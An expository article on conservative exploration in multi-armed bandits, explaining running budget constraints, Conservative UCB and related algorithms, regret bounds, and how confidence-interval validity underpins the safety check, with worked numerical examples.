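# Lower confidence bounds as a safety check in online learning, and how the check can fail

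## Learning by trial while staying above a floor

Conservative exploration is the problem of learning by trial which of several actions gives the highest reward, without ever falling far behind an action whose reward is already acceptable. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum whenever a visitor clicks on something on its landing page. Its engineers developed the current page over years. The manager suspects that another page would earn a good deal more, but the only way to find out is to show other pages to real visitors. Zonlex needs its cash to operate and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Standard learning algorithms experiment so freely at the start that they could easily lose more.

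Internet companies usually handle this with an A/B test. They show the new page to a fixed share of the traffic, say 10%, and compare the results at the end. Even a page that earned nothing would cost only 10% of revenue. But if the two best pages earn nearly the same, the test must run for a very long time to tell them apart, and a company that stops early may discard the better one. The manager would like a method that experiments more when the company can afford it and less when it can't.

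Little in this example is specific to web pages. Wu and colleagues mention dialogue systems, educational games and factory production, where departing too far from established practice may do more harm than good. Ten years later, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) applied the same kind of floor to learning from pairwise preferences in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*. Developers use this kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. Their reason for the floor is much like the manager's. Every comparison goes to a real person, and someone who keeps having to choose between two bad answers has little reason to stay.

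### Bandits and regret

The mathematical model for this kind of learning is the multi-armed bandit. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial to its end without adapting it as one drug began to look better. The name came in the 1950s from a two-lever machine that psychologists used to study how people learn which lever pays more ("one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine).

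A bandit problem runs over n rounds. In each round, the learner picks one action from a given set and receives a reward for it, but never sees what rewards the other actions would have given. In the version relevant here, each action has a fixed mean reward unknown to the learner, and each reward is that mean plus random noise. For Zonlex, a round is a visitor, an action is a page, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so a page's mean reward is the probability that a visitor clicks on it.

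Lattimore and Szepesvári give a small example of the difficulty. After five pulls of each lever, the left one has paid 4 dollars on average and the right one 2, and ten pulls remain. Staying with the left lever exploits what the player knows. Going back to the right lever is exploration. It probably costs money, but five pulls are weak evidence, and a player who never goes back will never find out whether the right lever was just unlucky.

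Regret measures how well a learner handles this. It is the expected reward lost by not playing the best action in every round. Write μ* for the mean of the best action and mₛ for the mean of whichever action the learner took in round s. Then

> regret after n rounds = n · μ* − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

Suppose the present page has a mean of 0.5 clicks per visitor and the best alternative has a mean of 0.6. A company that never experiments loses 0.1 clicks per visitor, or 100 clicks over a thousand visitors and 1,000 over ten thousand. Its regret is linear in the number of visitors, n, because the loss per visitor never falls. Good algorithms achieve regret that grows like the square root of n, or even the logarithm of n, so the average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero.

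### Confidence intervals, and why optimism starts badly

After trying an action some number of times, the learner has a sample mean, the average of the rewards from that action so far. A confidence interval is a range around the sample mean that contains the true mean with a stated probability. Its half-width is the distance from the sample mean to either end. The lower confidence bound is the sample mean minus the half-width, and the upper confidence bound is the sample mean plus the half-width.

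Computing a half-width requires an assumption about the noise, because an action that pays nothing for a million rounds and then pays a fortune would defeat any average. The usual assumption is sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of a stated scale σ. Formally, noise X with mean zero is σ-sub-Gaussian if

> E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ,

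and it follows that the probability of X exceeding some ε > 0 is at most exp(−ε²/(2σ²)). Normal noise with standard deviation σ qualifies. So does the noise of any reward confined between two values a and b, with σ = (b − a)/2, which makes σ one half for clicks. Exponentially distributed rewards do not qualify for any σ.

With a fixed number n of independent tries, and a probability p that the interval misses the true mean, a valid half-width is

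> σ · √(2 · ln(2/p) / n).

If 45 of 100 visitors click on a page, and we allow a 5% chance that the interval misses the true click rate, the half-width is 0.136 and the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.59. This is wide enough that the page could be clearly worse or clearly better than the present one. Four hundred visitors would halve the width. The formula treats the scale σ as known, so someone has to supply it. A safety check also needs the intervals for all actions in all rounds to contain the true values at once (the validity event), which requires wider intervals than this one.

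Many bandit algorithms explore using a rule called optimism. In each round, the learner computes an upper confidence bound for every action and plays the action with the highest bound. An action's bound can be high because its rewards have been good or because the learner has hardly tried it. Playing a good action earns reward, while playing a bad one shrinks its confidence interval and lowers its upper bound, so the learner moves on to another action.

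The rule performs worst at the beginning. An action with no data has an infinite upper bound, so the learner tries every action at least once, however bad, and usually more than once. Suppose Zonlex knows from long use that its present page has a mean of 0.5, and a new page has a true mean of 0.2. After ten visitors and two clicks, the new page's half-width at the 5% level is 0.43 and its upper bound is 0.63, so the optimistic rule chooses it over the present page. If the sample mean stays at 0.2, the upper bound drops below 0.5 only after 21 visitors. A page with a mean of 0.45 would need 738, because the number of tries grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two pages' means.

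This is fine for long-run regret. Ruling out a bad page takes only 21 rounds, and the near misses that take hundreds of rounds lose little in each. But the bad rounds come first. With ten new pages of mean 0.2, an optimistic learner would show bad pages to roughly its first 210 visitors before it went back to the old page. Those visitors would produce 42 clicks on average, compared with 105 if they had seen the old page. This is a 60% loss, well over the 10% the manager allowed.

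### The running constraint and the budget

Call the trusted page the baseline action and its mean reward μ₀. (Some papers call it the default arm.) Let α be the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up, 0.1 for Zonlex. The running constraint is then

> m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀ for every round t.

In every round, the total expected reward so far must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline action would have earned by then. The constraint is demanding because it applies in every round. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work imposed the floor only at one fixed future time, and an algorithm can satisfy that rule while staying far below the floor for most of the time before then.

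The sums use mean rewards rather than the rewards actually received, so a run of unlucky visitors doesn't count as a violation, and a run of lucky ones can't hide one. This simplifies the mathematics, but the manager's income depends on the clicks visitors actually make. *Conservative Bandits* contains both versions and uses the one with means wherever rewards are random.

The budget is the amount by which the learner is above the floor:

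> budget after round t = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ − (1 − α) · t · μ₀.

A negative budget is a violation. Each round changes the budget by the mean of the chosen action minus (1 − α)μ₀. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 the floor rises by 0.45 per round, and the changes look like this:

| Mean of the action played | Change in the budget |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 (the baseline action) | +0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
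| 0.2 | −0.25 |

So each round of the baseline action adds 0.05 to the budget, and each play of the action with mean 0.2 removes 0.25, as much as five baseline rounds add. After ten baseline rounds the budget is 0.5. Two plays of the bad action bring it to zero, and a third is a violation. An action with a mean between 0.45 and 0.5 is worse than the baseline but still adds to the budget, because the floor is below the baseline's mean.

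The same arithmetic applies to the experiment with the new pages. Ruling out one page of mean 0.2 took 21 tries, which reduce the budget by 5.25, and the baseline needs 105 rounds to make that up. For ten such pages it needs 1,050. An optimistic learner without a constraint does all of this exploration at the start, and its budget after 210 rounds is −52.5. The number of baseline rounds needed rises quickly as α shrinks. At α = 0.01, a baseline round adds only 0.005, so it takes 59 of them to offset a single try of the bad page.

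These numbers are made up, but Deb and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of preference learning. Their unconstrained learners fell below the floor in early rounds in nearly all the settings they tried. The data were synthetic, so we can't infer from this result how often a deployed system would fall below the floor.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies a stricter rule, the per-action constraint, which requires every action to have a mean of at least (1 − α)μ₀. The action with mean 0.2 is therefore never allowed, however large the surplus from earlier rounds. The running constraint lets a learner use that surplus to offset poor rounds. This suits a company's revenue much better than a clinical trial, where good results for earlier patients don't help the patient who gets the poor treatment.

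### Two ways for a check to fail

The learner doesn't know all the means, so it cannot compute its budget. Instead, it proposes an action optimistically and computes a lower confidence bound on what the budget would be after that action. The safety check allows the action if this bound is not negative. Otherwise, the learner plays the baseline action.

Such a check can let a harmful action through when the lower bound lies above the action's true mean. Take the page with mean 0.2 again. It gets at least three clicks from its first five visitors about 6% of the time. With exactly three clicks and σ = 0.5, the half-width is 0.61 and the lower bound is below zero, so the page adds no credit in the check. If σ is set to 0.1 instead, the half-width shrinks to 0.12 and the lower bound becomes 0.48, which is above the 0.45 by which the floor rises. The check then counts each play of the page as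 a small gain for the budget, when each play in fact removes 0.25.

The check can also block harmless actions, because the lower bound lies too far below the truth. For example, suppose a page with mean 0.6, which is better than the baseline, has 60 clicks from 100 visitors. With σ = 0.5 the lower bound is 0.46, and the check correctly counts the page as adding to the budget. With σ = 1 the lower bound is 0.33, and the check counts every play as a loss of 0.12. When the budget is nearly empty, the learner then returns to the baseline action, even though the page would have filled the budget faster. The learner stays above the floor, but its regret grows, and the baseline rounds provide no new data about the blocked page.

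How bad this gets depends on whether the bound tightens as data arrives. Deb and colleagues prove that in preference learning, a lower bound on the total value of two options can stay loose however much data arrives, because comparing them reveals only the difference between their values, not their overall level. They show that a safety check carried over unchanged from learning with numerical rewards can then lead to linear regret, even if the learner knows the baseline's values exactly.

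## 2016: the first check on a running budget

Wu and colleagues compare their safety check with two simpler ways to protect a baseline. One biases a standard learning algorithm towards the baseline action, but it can fall below the floor within a few rounds. The other plays only the baseline action until the surplus is large enough to offset all later mistakes, which may take most of the available time.

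### Favouring the baseline action

Regret against an action is the expected reward lost by not playing that action in every round. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, asked whether a learner can guarantee unusually small regret against one chosen action, and how much this raises its regret against the others. His example is a company that tries new strategies but wants to lose very little if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. The running constraint requires that regret against the baseline action never exceed α · μ₀ · t. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, this allows a loss of 0.05 clicks per visitor, or 500 clicks after 10,000 visitors.

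If the learner saw the rewards of all actions in every round, it could keep its regret against one action small with almost no increase in its regret against the others. In a bandit problem the increase is large, because the learner has to give up reward to find out about the other actions. Lattimore proved that if an algorithm's worst-case regret against one of K actions is B, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least of the order nK/B. If B stays constant as n grows, the worst-case regret against every other action is linear in n.

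His algorithm Unbalanced MOSS, a modification of an earlier algorithm called MOSS, reaches this limit up to a constant factor. The user fixes the number of rounds n and an achievable regret target Bᵢ for each action. In each round the algorithm plays the action with the highest score:

> score = sample mean + exploration bonus − Bᵢ/n.

The bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries the action more often. The algorithm deducts little from the score of an action with a small target, so it returns to that action more readily. After n rounds, the expected regret against action i is at most 252 · Bᵢ.

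This does not protect Zonlex in its first weeks. For 10,000 visitors, four new pages and α = 0.1, the settings that Wu and colleagues use for this algorithm deduct 0.014 from the old page's score and 0.028 from each new page's. But an untried page has an infinite score, and a new page that one visitor has seen has a bonus above 5, so these deductions make no difference at the start. If the first visitor sees the old page and the second sees a page with mean 0.2, the budget is −0.2 after two visitors. Lattimore's guarantee covers only the expected total after round n. Choosing suitable targets also requires knowing μ₀ in advance.

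### Saving up first

The crudest way to save up needs no statistics. Wu and colleagues imagine that Zonlex plans for the next five years. If it keeps the old page for the first four and a half, it will have earned 90% of what that page would earn in five. No page can earn less than zero, so Zonlex can experiment freely for the last six months.

BudgetFirst shortens the wait by using a regret bound. Suppose that, with high probability, UCB ("upper confidence bound", the usual name for the optimistic rule) loses at most R over n rounds. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so R/(αμ₀) baseline rounds are enough to cover R. BudgetFirst then runs UCB without further checks.

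BudgetFirst can wait too long before trying a new page, because it sets the waiting period by dividing R, which grows like the square root of n, by the small number αμ₀. Suppose that R = 5√n and αμ₀ = 0.05. With 10,000 visitors, R is 500 and the waiting period is 10,000 rounds, so the company never tries a new page. With a million visitors, it waits for 100,000 rounds. If the best new page is clearly better than the old one, the company loses reward in each of those rounds.

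In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yang, Wu and colleagues showed that much of this wait is unnecessary. The floor rises more slowly than the baseline's reward, which leaves some slack in every exploring round too, so the surplus has to cover only part of R. If UCB's regret after t rounds is never above 5√t, its total reward is never more than 5√t − 0.05t below the floor. This bound peaks at 125, when t is 2,500, so a surplus of 125 is enough for any n. Building that surplus takes 2,500 baseline rounds. Yang and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how far the baseline is from the best action, which shortens the wait further.

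So saving up first is a better idea than the 2016 analysis suggested. But it fixes the waiting period in advance from a worst-case bound, so the company has to wait just as long even if the new page is excellent.

### Conservative UCB, line by line

Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose instead, explores whenever the budget allows it and returns to the baseline action when it doesn't. In round t it does the following:

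1. It sets both the upper and the lower bound of the baseline action to μ₀, which this version takes as known.
2. For each new action, with s tries so far, it computes the upper and lower bounds from the half-width √(ψ(s)/s). If a lower bound is negative, it replaces it with zero.
3. It takes the action with the highest upper bound as the proposed action.
4. It computes ξₜ, a lower confidence bound on what the budget would be after playing the proposed action.
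5. If ξₜ is zero or more, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline action.

The formula for step 4 is

> ξₜ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓ(proposed action) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀,

where ℓₛ is the present lower bound of the action played in round s. If every interval contains its true mean, ξₜ is never above the true budget, so an action that passes the check cannot break the floor.

The function ψ sets the width of the intervals. Wu and colleagues assume noise with σ = 1 and give ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ) as a simple choice, where K is now the number of new actions. The half-width for a fixed number of tries had 2 ln(2/p) in the same place. The factors K and s³ widen the intervals so that the intervals hold for all actions and after any number of tries. For practical use, Wu and colleagues prefer a second formula, which grows only like ln ln s, but they state it without proof. A referee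 for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, found the formula "a little magical" and asked for a proof.

Clipping the lower bound at zero in step 2 allows the learner to start. The interval of an untried action is infinitely wide, so without the clip its lower bound would be minus infinity, and no surplus would be large enough to allow trying it. The clip is valid because the paper assumes that all means lie between 0 and 1. A single try can reduce the budget by at most (1 − α)μ₀, the amount by which the floor rises in one round. A page that could lose money would violate this assumption, and the check would need some other known limit on the loss.

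The sum in step 4 applies current lower bounds to past rounds too, so when new data raises an action's lower bound, every earlier try of that action counts for more. This greatly affects how soon the learner can stop returning to the baseline.

Wu and colleagues note that in step 5 the learner could play the action with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline action. If the intervals are valid, this adds at least as much to the budget and incurs less regret. They recommend it in practice, but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. Another referee for ICML asked why the algorithm doesn't choose the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass the check.

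### A worked example with one new page

Suppose Zonlex tests a single new page, with μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so that ψ(s) = 2 ln(s³/0.05). Let the new page's true mean be 0.6 and, to remove chance from the example, let its sample mean be exactly 0.6 after every try. Its upper bound is then always above 0.5, so it is the proposed action in every round. Without the safety check, an optimistic learner would show the page to every visitor and have no regret, so any regret here comes from the check.

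After b baseline rounds and s tries of the new page, with λ as the new page's lower bound, the check allows the next try if

> 0.05 · b + (s + 1) · (λ − 0.45) ≥ 0.

At the start λ is zero, and the check treats the new page as if nobody would click on it. Each try then needs 0.45 of surplus, which takes nine baseline rounds to build. The first nine visitors see the old page, the tenth sees the new one, and the pattern repeats. The table shows how this pattern changes as data comes in.

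| Tries of the new page so far | Half-width | Lower bound λ | Baseline rounds required before the next try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0 | 99 |
| 93 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 842 |
| 200 | 0.435 | 0.165 | 1,145 |
| 400 | 0.324 | 0.276 | 1,394 |
| 620 | 0.268 | 0.332 | 1,468 |
| 1,000 | 0.218 | 0.382 | 1,358 |
| 2,335 | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0 |

The lower bound stays at zero for the first 92 tries of the new page. By the time the 93rd try makes it positive, the old page has had 837 visitors. After that, the new page gets a larger share of the traffic. The required number of visitors to the old page peaks at 1,468 after about 620 tries and then falls, so everyone sees the new page from about the 2,090th visitor on.

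At that point λ is 0.33, well below the 0.45 by which the floor rises each round. It passes 0.45 only after 2,335 tries. The learner can stop playing the baseline much earlier because each new try also raises the value of the 620 tries before it, and these increases outweigh the apparent loss on the new try.

The 1,468 baseline rounds lost 0.1 clicks each, about 147 in total. The true budget was never in danger, because the new page is better than the old one and so every round added to the budget. After the last baseline round, the true budget was about 166, while its lower bound was close to zero.

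Much of this caution comes from the width of the intervals. Clicks have σ = 0.5, so intervals half as wide would still be valid, and with them the learner plays 289 baseline rounds instead of 1,468. If we keep σ = 1 but use the paper's second formula for ψ, it plays 301. Tightening the floor to α = 0.01, with the original intervals, raises the total to about 23,200 baseline rounds, 99 of them before the first try.

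### When the baseline's mean is unknown

A company may not know its baseline's mean, μ₀, exactly, particularly if the baseline is new or conditions have changed. The learner can then compute a confidence interval for μ₀ as well, but it must be careful about which end it uses where, because μ₀ appears twice in the budget. It counts as reward in the b rounds where the learner played the baseline action, and it sets the floor in all t rounds.

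The obvious approach, using the lower bound for the income and the upper bound for the floor, would count the same uncertainty against the learner twice. In the example, with the same ψ for the baseline and a sample mean of exactly 0.5, the learner would have to play the baseline for about 109,000 rounds before its first try.

Wu and colleagues subtract one from the other before they apply any bound. What remains is (b − (1 − α)t) · μ₀, and they replace μ₀ by its upper confidence bound:

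ξₜ′ is the sum of the lower bounds for all tries of new actions, including the proposed one, plus (b − (1 − α)t) times the upper bound of the baseline.

If b is smaller than (1 − α)t, the bracket is negative, so using the upper bound on μ₀ makes the remaining demand as large as it could plausibly be. If b is at least (1 − α)t, the baseline rounds alone have earned enough to meet the floor, whatever μ₀ is. In the example, the learner still makes its first try after nine baseline rounds, because the bracket is then exactly zero. Uncertainty about μ₀ matters later, and the learner plays about 4,690 baseline rounds in total, roughly three times as many as when it knows μ₀.

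*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which an error shared by the estimates for a new action and for the baseline is counted twice.

### What the constraint costs

For the version with known μ₀, the paper's main theorem bounds the regret. Write Δ₀ for the gap between the best action's mean and the baseline's, Δᵢ for the same gap for new action i, and L for ψ(n), which grows like the logarithm of n. If the validity event has probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the running constraint holds in every round and the regret after n rounds is at most

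> Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

The first sum runs over the new actions that are worse than the best one, and the second over all new actions. The first sum is the regret UCB would have without a constraint, and the other two terms are the regret the constraint adds. In the worst case the bound is of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀). The added regret therefore hardly grows with n, whereas in the original analysis of BudgetFirst the constraint multiplies the entire regret by 1/(αμ₀).

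The proof counts the rounds spent on each kind of action. UCB proposes a bad new action only while that action's upper bound is at least as high as the best mean. When the intervals are valid, the upper bound is at most two half-widths above the action's true mean, so the learner tries the action at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times. The safety check can only replace some of these tries with baseline rounds, so it never increases their number.

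To count the baseline rounds, look at the last one in which the check blocked a proposed action. The lower bound on the budget was negative at that moment. So the surplus from the baseline rounds, αμ₀ for each, was smaller than the apparent cost of all tries of new actions, plus at most 1 for the proposed try. For an action with mean m and s tries, the apparent cost is at most

> s · ((1 − α)μ₀ − m) + 2√(L · s).

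The first term is the true effect on the budget, and the second comes from uncertainty. If m is above (1 − α)μ₀, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the second, so the apparent reduction in the budget has a maximum, however often the learner tries the action. If m is at or below (1 − α)μ₀, the action is worse than the baseline, and the reduction is bounded because the learner tries the action at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times. In both cases, the apparent reduction is at most a multiple of L. Dividing it by αμ₀ gives the number of baseline rounds, and the learner loses Δ₀ in each.

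The published proof has √(L · s) here without the factor 2. But the lower bound can be two half-widths below the true mean, because the sample mean may already be one half-width too low. Correcting this changes the 6 in the theorem to an 8 and leaves the order of the regret unchanged.

These constants are too large for planning. In the example with one new page and n = 10,000, the theorem bounds the regret at about 7,360 clicks. A company that never tried the new page would lose only 1,000, and the algorithm loses 147. For an unknown μ₀, Wu and colleagues prove almost the same bound, with a 7 in place of the 6.

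Both theorems hold with high probability. A company that only needs its total to stay above the floor on average across possible runs can use the same algorithm with δ = 1/n and α reduced to (α − δ)/(1 − δ). For 10,000 visitors, this lowers α from 0.1 to 0.0999.

### Why some cost is unavoidable

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the added cost? Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case it cannot. Take any algorithm whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n, whatever the means of the K new actions are. If μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1 and n is large enough, there are means for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

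> K/(51.5 · αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2.

The first term arises because the constraint limits how much the learner can test. Suppose every new action is worse than the baseline by a small gap g. To distinguish such an action from one that is better by g, the learner needs about 1/(4g²) tries. Each try loses g, so testing all K actions loses K/(4g). The constraint allows a total loss of αμ₀n, which the tests would use up if g is K/(4αμ₀n). A learner that tests less will miss an action that is better by g, and over n rounds this loses about gn, which is K/(4αμ₀).

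This matches the regret theorem up to constants and the logarithmic factor L. For a manager with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, however, the second term, which is the ordinary regret from learning, is larger wherever the theorem applies. The first term matters when α is small and n is not too large. With α = 0.01, it is larger between 100 and about 780 rounds per new action.

The lower bound uses the constraint only at round n, so an algorithm that has to meet the floor only at the end, like Lattimore's, has the same worst-case limit as one that has to meet it in every round.

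Yang and colleagues later refined the first term to the order of KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), which accounts for how good the baseline is. With αμ₀ = 0.05, a baseline that is 0.1 below the best action gives about 13K, and one that is only 0.01 below gives about 3K. The second figure is smaller because a round spent on a nearly optimal baseline loses very little. They also note that the 2016 term holds only when Δ₀ is at least nine times αμ₀. In that range the two bounds agree up to constants.

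### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated data with five actions. The baseline had a mean of 0.5, one new action had 0.6 and the other three had 0.4. One experiment fixed n at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1, and the other fixed α at 0.1 and let n grow to 100,000. They set δ = 1/n and averaged each data point over about 4,000 runs.

Regret per round rose as α approached zero, as the theorem predicts. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB did much worse than plain UCB at first but nearly matched it by the end of the longer runs. Not knowing μ₀ made a relatively small difference. Unbalanced MOSS achieved very low regret by exploring early, but it violated the constraint in the first rounds.

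The test is mild because no action can reduce the budget much. Trying an action with mean 0.4 reduces it by 0.05, which a single baseline round restores. The published graphs also show only regret, although the algorithm is meant to keep the budget above zero. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) plots the budget in simulations with rewards of 0 or 1. Plain UCB's budget was negative part of the time, while the algorithms that checked the constraint in every round never violated it.

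## The validity event: what must hold for the check to work

Conservative UCB, the algorithm from 2016, is safe whenever the validity event holds, meaning that every action's confidence interval contains its true mean in every round. The proof from this assumption takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The safety proof

The budget is zero before the first round. Take any round t and suppose the budget was not negative after round t − 1.

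The learner plays the proposed action only if ξₜ is at least zero, where ξₜ is the sum of the lower bounds of all actions played so far, including the proposed one, minus the floor. On the validity event, no lower bound is above the mean it bounds, so the true budget after the round is at least ξₜ, and therefore at least zero.

If the learner plays the baseline action, the budget starts the round nonnegative and rises by αμ₀. In both cases the budget is nonnegative after round t, so by induction the running constraint holds in every round.

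After an allowed action, unlike in the other case, the argument doesn't depend on the previous budget, because ξₜ recomputes the whole total from current data. So if an invalid interval lets the budget fall below zero in round 50, the budget is back at zero or above the next time the learner plays a proposed action with valid intervals.

With a known μ₀, the safety proof uses only the lower ends of the intervals. The upper ends matter for regret.

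The proof and the intervals behind it use the following:

- **Honest records.** The reward in the log is the reward that the action produced.
- **A correct noise scale.** The true σ is no larger than the one in the formula for the half-width.
- **Fixed means.** Rewards from last month's visitors estimate the same number that determines next month's.
- **A valid baseline value.** The learner knows μ₀, or has an upper bound that really is above it.
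- **Rewards with a known minimum.** No mean is negative, so clipping the lower bounds at zero is valid.

The noise must also remain sub-Gaussian given everything that happened before, because the learner chooses its actions in response to earlier rewards. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) states this condition explicitly. Its algorithm estimates one set of parameters for all actions, and the validity event is that the true parameters lie in the confidence set in every round. The algorithm also takes σ and, in its basic form, the baseline's true rewards as inputs.

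### Why all actions and all rounds

Suppose Zonlex tests 20 new pages and computes one 95% interval for each. If the pages' results are independent and each interval misses its page's true mean exactly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses is 64%. An optimistic learner is also likely to rely on an interval that misses, because it chooses pages with high sample means, and some of those means are high only by luck.

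Looking repeatedly at one page causes a similar problem, and the safety check requires a look before every visitor. For normal noise, the exact 95% interval after s tries has a half-width of 1.96σ/√s. If the company looks once, the interval misses the true mean 5% of the time. If it looks ten times, after equal batches of visitors, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. With a hundred looks, it is about 37%.

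More data does not solve this problem. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sample mean of s normal rewards with σ = 1 will repeatedly be almost √(2 ln ln s / s) away from the true mean, however long the run. Because ln ln s grows without limit, an interval around the sample mean whose half-width is any constant divided by √s will eventually exclude the true mean with probability one.

The difference between a fixed-time guarantee and the one the check needs is the position of "for every s". Write C(s) for the interval after s tries and p for the allowed error:

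A fixed-time guarantee means that, for every s, P(C(s) contains μ) ≥ 1 − p. An all-times guarantee means that P(for every s, C(s) contains μ) ≥ 1 − p.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the same difference, noting that "for every s" is inside the probability in a confidence sequence, which is a sequence of intervals with the second guarantee. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this guarantee is equivalent to validity at any random time, even one chosen after seeing all the data. A safety check needs this because the data determine when it first lets a page through.

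The validity event only needs to cover every number of tries for each page, because a page's interval changes only when the learner shows that page. We can treat each page's rewards as a stack drawn before the first visitor arrives, with the learner taking the next reward from the stack each time it shows the page. The validity event then concerns the average of the first s rewards in each stack, for every s, and the learner's choices cannot change those averages.

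### Checking the union bound

The simplest way to handle many intervals at once is a union bound. The probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most the sum of the individual probabilities of a miss. This sum must stay small even over infinitely many intervals, so later intervals get smaller shares of the allowed error.

The simple choice of Wu and colleagues, ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ), divides the error this way. For noise with σ = 1, the probability that the interval after s tries misses on either side is at most

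> 2 · exp(−ψ(s)/2) = 2δ/(Ks³).

Adding this up over K actions and all s gives

> 2δ · (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …) ≈ 2.4δ.

The paper states that the total is at most δ by a tail bound (Hoeffding's inequality) and union bounds, but that calculation appears to give 2.4δ. The total is still 1.2δ when counting only misses at the lower end, which are the ones that matter for safety with a known baseline. Adding a factor of 3 inside the logarithm, so that ψ(s) = 2 ln(3Ks³/δ), fixes this by reducing the full total to 0.8δ.

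The repair adds few baseline rounds. In the earlier example with one new page of mean 0.6, it raises the number from 1,468 to 1,551. For normal noise, the original formula probably gives wide enough intervals even without the repair, so the error is only in the proof. If we replace the general tail bound with exact normal probabilities, the sum for one page and δ = 0.05 is about 1.7%, which is below δ.

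The paper's second formula for ψ, which it gives without proof, has a more serious problem. Its growing term is c · ln ln(1 + s), where c is 1.40 for one new page and δ = 0.05, and smaller for more pages or a smaller δ. By the law of the iterated logarithm, c must be at least 2 for normal noise with σ = 1. With the paper's smaller c, the interval of any action the learner keeps trying will, with probability one, eventually miss the true value, although the validity event is supposed to hold in all rounds with probability 1 − δ.

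A lost factor of two would explain this. Doubling the formula brings c to 2.81 and matches the leading 2 in the simple formula. It also raises the number of baseline rounds in the example from 301 to 613. The law applies to unlimited runs, so we can't use it to work out how often the original intervals fail within 10,000 visitors, but the ICML referee still had good reason to ask for a proof.

### Confidence sequences

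A union bound over every number of tries is looser than necessary. The sample means after 1,000 and 1,001 tries are almost the same, but the bound adds their error probabilities without accounting for the overlap.

Howard and colleagues trace the idea of a confidence sequence back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. One of their own constructions, stitching, starts from an inequality that covers all times at once. Let S(s) be the sum of the noise in the first s rewards, with σ = 1. For any λ > 0,

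> P(S(s) ≥ ln(1/p)/λ + λs/2 for some s) ≤ p.

So the summed noise crosses a straight line with probability at most p, however long the run. Dividing that line by s leaves a half-width that never falls below λ/2, so one line isn't enough. Stitching therefore splits the run into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and chooses a line for each stretch that is tight within it. The union bound then has to cover only the stretches, of which there are about log₂ s after s tries. This is why the half-width contains ln ln s where the simple formula has ln s.

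For independent rewards with σ = 1, this gives the explicit half-width

> 1.7 · √((ln ln(2s) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/p)) / s).

For K pages, we can replace p with δ/K. The table compares half-widths for one page at the 5% level. The union-bound column includes the factor of 3.

| Tries | Valid at one fixed time | Union bound over all tries | Stitched confidence sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
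| 100 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.223 | 0.130 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.042 |

In the example with one new page, the stitched sequence reduces the number of baseline rounds to 545. Howard and colleagues recommend it mainly for its simple formula. They also compute a tighter sequence numerically, which is at most twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size. No sequence is tightest at every sample size, so the user has to choose where precision matters most.

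### What delta promises

δ is one probability for the whole run. If a hundred companies ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05 and all its assumptions held, on average at most five of them would ever have a wrong interval. It is not a 5% risk per visitor or per page.

δ also covers only the chance of unlucky noise. It does not include the chance that an engineer entered too small a σ or that a logging error counts some clicks twice, and making δ smaller does not reduce either chance.

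The company can't tell during the run whether the event holds, because it would need to know the true means. If the event fails, the theorem puts no limit on the loss. It doesn't rule out the learner showing all 10,000 visitors a page that nobody clicks on and finishing 4,500 clicks below the floor.

This worst case explains why the version of Wu and colleagues for the average over possible runs, with δ = 1/n, needs the stricter share α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). When the event holds, the total after t rounds is at least (1 − α′)μ₀t. When it fails, they count the total as zero, which is the lowest it can be. This gives

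> expected total ≥ (1 − δ) · (1 − α′) · μ₀ · t = (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

The stricter α′ makes up for the runs that count as zero. If δ were 0.05 instead of 1/n, α = 0.1 would give α′ = 0.053. The expected regret rises by at most δn, which is one click when δ = 1/n.

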